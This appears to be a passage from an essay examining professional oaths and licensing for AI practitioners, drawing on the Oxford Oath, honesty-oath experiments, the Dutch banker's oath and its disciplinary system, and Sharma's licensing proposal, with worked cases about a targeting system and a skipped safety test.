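Nikolaos Siafakas, a doctor and professor of thoracic medicine at the University of Crete, wrote the strictest version. His main worry is a future AI more intelligent than people. His 2021 paper, *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, proposes an oath in which scientists promise never to use AI to develop autonomous, nuclear, biological, chemical or other lethal weapons, and never to wage cyberwar or poison data. They also promise to declare conflicts of interest and to take all necessary steps to prevent professional misconduct, even at the risk of death. A later promise to improve space travel seems out of place beside these, and hardly any employee could sincerely promise to risk death.

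Siafakas argues that earlier oaths for scientists failed because they came after the nuclear bomb, when nobody could stop the arms race, and that AI scientists still have time. Project Maven had already weakened this argument three years earlier. He is more realistic about enforcement. He would warn scientists that they could lose the right to work in AI for breaking the oath, but he recognises that somebody would first have to define malpractice. He therefore proposes ethics committees, regulators with influence over research funding, and eventually a treaty enforced by a world court. He concedes that the doctors' oath did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

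The other researchers D'Agostino (2022) asked for *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* were divided. John Nosta, an adviser to Google on health, thought an oath was more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution, and pointed out that societies manage fire with legislation and insurance. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist in Toronto, found the comparison with medicine "too impoverished" to guide research. Valerie Pasquarella, a visiting researcher at Google, saw an oath as a step in the right direction because AI practitioners need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects. She describes the gap well, but an oath would not itself introduce licensing or bring practitioners into contact with those people.

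A later Time opinion piece, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, calls for a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could evolve beyond human control. It complains that engineers, unlike medical students, graduate without pledging to "first, do no harm", but many medical students never say those words either.

### The Oxford Oath

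Most of these oaths had a single author, but the Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners came out of about a year of discussion at the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a research project based in the university's theology faculty. Lyndon Drake, a college chaplain who helps to lead the project, writes in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026) that people in industry had approached the faculty for ethical guidance, and that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had also suggested an oath.

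The initial group of Christian academics brought in engineers, scientists, philosophers and people of other traditions, according to OCTAI's *Methodology*. In September 2025 OCTAI held a two-day, invitation-only workshop to produce a first version. Participants' reading included a paper on what AI could learn from the medical profession, according to the Ian Ramsey Centre's *OCTAI Workshop 3*. OCTAI's *Looking Ahead* (2025) later described the event as "a beginning, not a conclusion".

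In 2026 OCTAI published a draft of the oath on GitHub and invited anyone to propose changes. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* contains the oath and an open letter that serves as its preamble. Those taking the oath swear before witnesses, either "in the presence of God" or in the light of truth and conscience. They make nine promises, in three groups, and then a tenth to uphold the oath's integrity.

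- **Disposition.** The practitioner will bring optimism and caution to the work, approach it with humility and honour the dignity of humanity.
- **Vision.** The practitioner will make the work governable and a support for proper human judgement, give it worthy motivations and objects of attention, and develop it for the common good.
- **Responsibility.** The practitioner will build appropriate truthfulness into the work and describe it honestly, build with restraint and towards justice, peace and care of the natural world, and respect human identity, creativity and dignified work.

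The oath can end with either a prayer for the grace to keep these promises or a secular hope that truth and conscience will guide the person taking it. Like Lasagna's oath, it contains no curse and no plain promise to do no harm.

Every promise in the Oxford Oath binds the practitioner, which avoids the confusion of Etzioni's "My AI will". The promise to make work governable is the most useful new idea in any of these texts. An engineer could keep it by giving operators a way to inspect, correct and stop a system, and an outsider could check whether those controls exist. An outsider could also check the promise of honest description, much as with the modelers' promise to give no false comfort. Elsewhere the oath requires "appropriate" truthfulness, "proper" judgement and "worthy" motivations, and each swearer decides what those words mean.

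The letter is more definite in places. Its signatories regret that AI has eroded attention, misused data and displaced dignified work. They hold that intelligence does not give an AI system the same moral worth as a person. But they promise only to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when conflicts arise at work, and they acknowledge a "wide variation in individual agency to effect change or speak out".

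That concession reflects the people OCTAI wanted to reach. Drake says that the vast majority of people who work in AI don't lead companies or governments but still make moral decisions every day. An engineer whose visa depends on the job can't take the same risks as a chief executive, and an oath that ignored this would put the heaviest burden on the people with the least protection. But a chief executive who signs the letter takes on no greater duty to speak than a junior programmer does.

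The letter has 97 confirmed signatories, according to OCTAI's signing page, *Oxford Open Letter on AI*. Signing endorses the letter but is separate from swearing the oath. In June 2026, Drake said OCTAI would reflect on the oath for some months before trying to form a fellowship of people who had professed it, because an oath ought to last. At that point, OCTAI had not announced anyone who had sworn the oath.

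### An engineer and a targeting system

Suppose a defence contractor asks an engineer to write software that finds vehicles in drone video and ranks them as targets, with an officer approving each strike.

Microsoft's six principles would mostly affect how the engineer tests the software. The company's book warns that an object detector may fail in poor light, so the engineer would have to test the software at night and tell the officer how often it fails. Smith's phrase "do no harm" would forbid the project if he meant it literally, since weapons are meant to harm, but he never turned the phrase into an oath.

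Etzioni's oath would allow the engineer to proceed with humility. Its promise that "my AI" will prevent harm provides little guidance, because the contractor can argue that accurate targeting spares bystanders. The engineer would have a much stronger objection if the contractor later wanted to remove the officer, since the technology would then be playing God and taking over a human role.

Weaver's oath might stop the project because engineers who take it promise to explain any output. An engineer who couldn't explain why the software marked a particular lorry as a target would break that promise.

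The Oxford Oath would push the engineer to make the officer's approval meaningful by providing enough time and information to reject a target and a reliable way to halt the system. It would also require honesty about the error rate. Whether the engineer should accept the job depends on the meaning of "conditions that support justice, peace", a phrase that a pacifist and a soldier could both swear to in good faith. An engineer who objects but can't afford to lose the job could point to the letter's words about limited agency and stay quiet.

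Only Siafakas's oath directly requires practitioners to refuse such work. But an engineer who only labels objects in drone footage, the kind of help Google gave Project Maven, could say that someone else was building the weapon.

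## Do oaths change conduct, and can they be enforced?

One criticism of these oaths, even Siafakas's, is that they are only symbolic, since people who swear them might behave exactly as they would have anyway. Another is that they can't be enforced, since nobody can detect or punish a breach. The best evidence on both comes from people who don't build AI, including volunteers in a tax game and Dutch bank staff, whom the law has required to swear an oath since 2015.

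### Twenty-one oaths and a tax game

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, paid 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to sort odd and even numbers in a timed task. Participants earned 49 pence on average, reported their earnings, and paid 35% of the reported sum in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Anyone who reported less kept more, and nobody was punished for it. The researchers measured tax compliance as the share of real earnings that a person reported.

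One group took no oath, while everyone else saw one of 21 oaths, which were a plain promise of honesty and 20 variations that the researchers had picked from 98 expert suggestions.

| What participants promised | Average tax compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% |
| To give honest information in this study (the plain oath) | 85.0% |
| The same, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% |
| The same, "upon my honor" | 84.5% |
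| The same, "I am an honest person" | 84.7% |
| The same, knowing that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% |
| The same, knowing that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% |
| To be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% |

Taken together, the oaths raised compliance by 3.9 percentage points. Ten had statistically significant effects, ranging from 4.5 to 8.5 points. These estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw gaps in the table. With the most effective oath, which named the exact act, 18.5% of people cheated, compared with 31.3% with no oath. Most of the other successful oaths defined dishonesty, pointed to who would lose by it, or mentioned what other people do and approve of. Oaths that appealed to honour, good character, trust or empathy had no credible effect.

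The ranking is only suggestive. Once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the variations reliably outperformed the plain oath, and the plain oath did not reliably outperform having no oath. Still, the ranking counts somewhat against the technologists' oaths, which are mostly about character. IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) reports that Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, advises companies to avoid general pledges and spell out the behaviour they want. By that standard, Derman and Wilmott's promise to give no false comfort about a model's accuracy is better drafted than the Oxford Oath's "appropriate" truthfulness.

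Compliance was also higher when participants swore just before reporting their income (87.4%) than when they swore before the sorting task, which took two minutes at most (85.0%). A delay of a few minutes therefore removed nearly half of the gain over no oath. Zickfeld and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter much, and they did not test how long the effect of an oath lasts. But an AI practitioner who swears at graduation may not face a serious test for ten years. By then the right answer may be unclear and a manager may be pressing for the wrong one, whereas nobody told the participants to cheat and they could gain only pennies by doing so.

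Other experiments also point to a small effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of studies in which cheating fell modestly overall but rose in one study. It also cites earlier research, especially outside the laboratory, in which oaths made no difference.

### Promises that other people know about

An oath can have a much larger effect when the person being advised knows about it. In a game in *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023), an adviser sees three cards and tells an investor how many carry a star. More stars mean better odds for the investor, but the adviser earns money from any investment, good or bad. With no oath, about 10% of advisers were fully truthful. That rose to about 40% when advisers swore to tell the truth but investors didn't know about the oath, and to about 75% when investors did know.

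Some lies in the game were undetectable because no card the investor later saw could contradict them. The share of advisers who told them fell from 87% with no oath to 23% with an oath that everyone knew about. So people sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, at least during an experiment.

AI practitioners would find this effect hard to reproduce because people who use software rarely know who built it or what oath the builders took. Even the banker's oath is not widely known. When Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed 198 people in the Netherlands, almost half either did not know of it or thought it unlikely to exist.

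They also cite the closest thing to a test of a lasting promise, a study by Heese and colleagues of an integrity pledge for Dutch accountants. Companies whose finance chiefs had taken the pledge made less use of discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that leave the most room to flatter profits. This is real evidence against the criticism that oaths are only symbolic. But accountants already work in an organised profession, so the pledge did not have to change their conduct by itself.

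### The Dutch banker's oath

The Netherlands was the first country to require its bankers by law to take an ethics oath, and Belgium adopted a similar measure in 2019. The Dutch oath is a useful comparison for AI because it covers a whole workforce of about 87,000 ordinary employees, not just the people in charge.

Bank employees promise to work ethically and carefully, and to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, with the customer's interests at the centre. They also promise to obey the laws and codes that apply to them, keep information confidential, not abuse their knowledge, act openly and accountably, and try to maintain trust in finance. They swear to God or simply promise at a ceremony arranged by their employer, and sign the text.

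For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (2022), Weitzel and Kirchler sent professional auditors posing as customers to 201 bank branches. Each "customer" wanted an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings. A well-known Dutch budgeting calculator recommended keeping €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to pay for the car. A loan would therefore have benefited the bank more than the customer.

- When the customer just described the situation, 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings.
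- When the customer first mentioned the banker's oath and asked what it was for, 29.9% did.
- When the customer instead complained that their own bank put profit before clients, and asked how this one protected its clients, 35.8% did. The difference from 46.3% was not statistically significant.

Weitzel and Kirchler infer that the oath stands for more than a reminder about customers' interests. Of the 67 advisers in each group, 31 put the loan first with no reminder, 24 after a reminder about customers' interests and 20 after a mention of the oath. The two kinds of reminder therefore differ by only four advisers, which is weak evidence for the inference. Mentioning the oath also did not change the average strength of the advice. It mainly raised the share of visits with neutral advice, from 4.5% to 17.9%.

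More importantly, every adviser in the study was already under the oath, so the study measures the effect of a reminder and doesn't show how unsworn advisers would have behaved. It does suggest that swearing the oath was not enough. The advisers had all promised to put customers at the centre, but when nobody mentioned the oath, nearly half steered the customer towards a needless loan.

It is also unclear whether conscience explains the improvement, because a customer who knows about the oath may know how to complain too. When the researchers asked 130 finance professionals for the most likely explanation, 30% chose the threat of a complaint, while about 48% chose a sense of moral duty or a reminder to act in the customer's interests. In 2017, Loonen and Rutgers studied bankers' perceptions of the oath and found scepticism.

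### How the bankers' discipline worked, and why it is ending

Unlike any of the AI oaths, the banker's oath came with a disciplinary system, which began work in April 2015. Staff who swear the oath become personally answerable to an independent foundation, Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, according to *Tussen eed en tucht* (2021), a report from the Dutch Banking Association (NVB). In its guidance for staff, the NVB explains that people can report a breach that harmed their interests for up to five years, even if the employee has left the bank. Colleagues can also report one another.

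According to a University of Groningen report by Herregodts and Winter, the foundation's director decides whether to drop a case, offer a settlement or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee. The committee can ban people from working in their profession. Investment Officer's *Beroepsverbod voor overtreden bankierseed* reports a six-month ban for an employee who had looked up customers' data without a work reason.

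There were only 3 rulings in 2016, 11 in 2017, 24 in 2018 and 21 in 2019. The low numbers alone don't prove that enforcement was weak. The 2019 rate was a little over two rulings for every 10,000 staff, while British medical tribunals heard about four cases for every 10,000 registered doctors in 2025.

A bigger problem was the system's limited power to investigate bank leaders. In 2022 a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, raised the case of ING, one of the country's largest banks. The disciplinary council had said it regretted that it lacked the powers to judge whether ING's former leaders had broken the oath. According to the written answer, discipline does depend on access to the relevant documents. Banning clerks for snooping will do little to prevent another financial crisis if the council can't examine the conduct of a bank's leaders.

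On 25 September 2026 the foundation announced that it was stopping because the banks had blocked every improvement to the system, as Nieuws.nl's *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt* (2026) reports. The finance ministry will not create an independent replacement, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken* (2026).

Some critics would scrap the staff oath too. HRIF.EU, which campaigns on human rights in finance, argues in *Het bancaire tuchtrecht kan opgeheven* (2026) that bankers no longer form a profession. It adds that the original aim was to judge the moral decisions of top bankers, and that the government lost sight of this when it extended the oath to all staff against the advice of the Council of State, which reviews Dutch legislation.

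### Could anyone enforce an oath in computing?

An oath would initially be harder to enforce in computing than in Dutch banking. Mannell and colleagues point out that computing, like mathematics, has no single professional body. A data scientist who breaks an oath therefore has no equivalent of the General Medical Council to answer to.

Governments can create a body to enforce an oath, as the Dutch did for bankers. The Dutch experience suggests that such a body would need a legal right to obtain documents and enough independence to survive a dispute with the industry.

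Mannell and colleagues also object that an oath blames individuals for systemic faults. If a lender's model treats poor neighbourhoods unfairly, the cause may be decades of biased records and a business plan that rewards the bias, neither of which any programmer chose. That is true, but personal duties can exist alongside the company's. Doctors answer for their own conduct even in badly run hospitals. Similarly, somebody decided which data the model would use and which tests to skip. Individuals should answer for decisions they control, but the company should answer for a fault that emerges from hundreds of reasonable decisions.

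Their hardest objection is that victims may not know who harmed them or how. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may not even know one was used, so a regulator that waited for the public to complain, as medical regulators largely do, would miss most of the harm.

Colleagues and employers can report breaches that victims can't see, and in the Netherlands they apparently did most of the reporting. In *Vragen van het lid Alkaya (SP) aan de Minister van Financiën*, a set of parliamentary questions, Alkaya (2018) said that the foundation had mainly handled cases that the banks themselves brought. But while a bank has good reason to report an employee who broke its rules, it has little reason to report one who followed a bad order. An AI oath would matter most when employees are given bad orders, and the Dutch model offers little help in those cases.

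### Sharma's proposal for a licence

Despite its title, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma, mainly proposes a mandatory licence for engineers who build commercial AI products. To get one, they would have to complete standardised training and demonstrate competence. Engineers would jointly set technical and ethical standards for each field of use, and would police themselves. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

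Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and some built, tested and deployed theirs in four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools. One review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals were already using such tools on patients. Under her scheme, errors like these in a life-or-death product would be malpractice. The example suits her case because competent people could have caught these mistakes, unlike the systemic faults that worry Mannell and colleagues.

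In an October 2026 interview with Gosier, Sharma stressed protecting engineers as much as punishing them. A professional association would set standards, investigate and discipline members, and defend them. Engineers could then object that an order violated professional standards "without having to resign". She called the plan "not a quick fix" and said professions grow when the people doing the work can meet, share information and improve their skills.

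It is hard to decide whom the plan should license. A licence for building commercial products would not obviously cover a researcher who gives a model away, or a product manager who sets the launch date. Covering everyone whose work shapes an AI system would mean licensing a huge and varied workforce. A narrower rule would require one licensed person to approve each release, much as licensed engineers in the United States sign and seal plans for public works. That would be easier to run and would make clear whom to ask when something goes wrong.

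Licensing also raises the question of what the licence-holder must do. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has not agreed on standards. Sharma replies that the field needs a profession for exactly that reason, since a profession would force it to mature. She may be right in the long run, but until the standards exist, a tribunal can't fairly punish anyone for breaching them.

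Industry could also capture the association. Most people with the expertise to write its standards work for the companies those standards would restrain, and large companies might welcome rules that small rivals can't afford. Sharma recognises the danger of professional protectionism, but counters that governments can be captured too and lack the expertise to regulate the details of AI design. The Dutch case should worry her more. Nieuws.nl's *Banken kunnen tuchtrecht zelf ontwikkelen, vindt NVB* (2026) reports that on the day the bankers' foundation gave up, the banks' association said banks could develop the disciplinary rules themselves. Self-regulation by engineers is better than this only if their association doesn't depend on their employers for money, evidence or permission.

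Politicians are most likely to object on the grounds of foreign competition. Sharma told Gosier that the United States won't slow down unless its rivals do, since China is producing comparably powerful models. A licensing rule that delayed American releases would meet the same resistance. The government could reduce the problem by applying the rule to every product sold in the country, domestic or foreign, as it does with medicines. This would protect American hospitals from a badly tested foreign product, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a foreign model or address a race for military advantage.

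### An order to skip the safety test

Suppose a company is about to release a model that answers patients' questions about medicines. The last safety test, which checks whether the model ever recommends a dangerous dose, would take two weeks. A manager tells the engineer in charge to skip it and release the model on Friday.

If the engineer has sworn the Oxford Oath and nothing else, the promise to describe the work honestly rules out telling hospitals that the model passed. The promise to build with restraint is a reason to refuse, though the manager could say that two weeks of extra testing is excessive. If the engineer refuses anyway, the company can give the job to someone who never swore the oath, and the model is still released on Friday. If the engineer gives in, no one investigates. A patient who takes the wrong dose cannot find out about the missing test.

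The oath might still help if colleagues know about it, because objecting is easier when everyone has heard you promise to. The tax game suggests a better version, in which the engineer signs a statement on the release form that day saying that this model has passed the dosage test. Signing it without the test would be a lie about a specific fact, which is harder to explain away than a lack of restraint, although a company in a hurry can drop the form.

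Now suppose the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the release, and the profession's standard for medical products requires the dosage test. The engineer can refuse and cite the standard. Replacing the engineer gains the manager little, because the replacement also needs a licence and would risk losing it. If the engineer approves the release without the test, a colleague can report it, and the association can demand the test records, hold a hearing and suspend the licence.

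Each step depends on a power that somebody has to grant. Without a right to the records, the association would be unable to proceed, as the Dutch council was with ING. Without legal protection against dismissal, an engineer who refuses may still be fired, even if they keep their licence. If managers don't need licences, the association can punish only the engineer who followed the order, not the manager who gave it.
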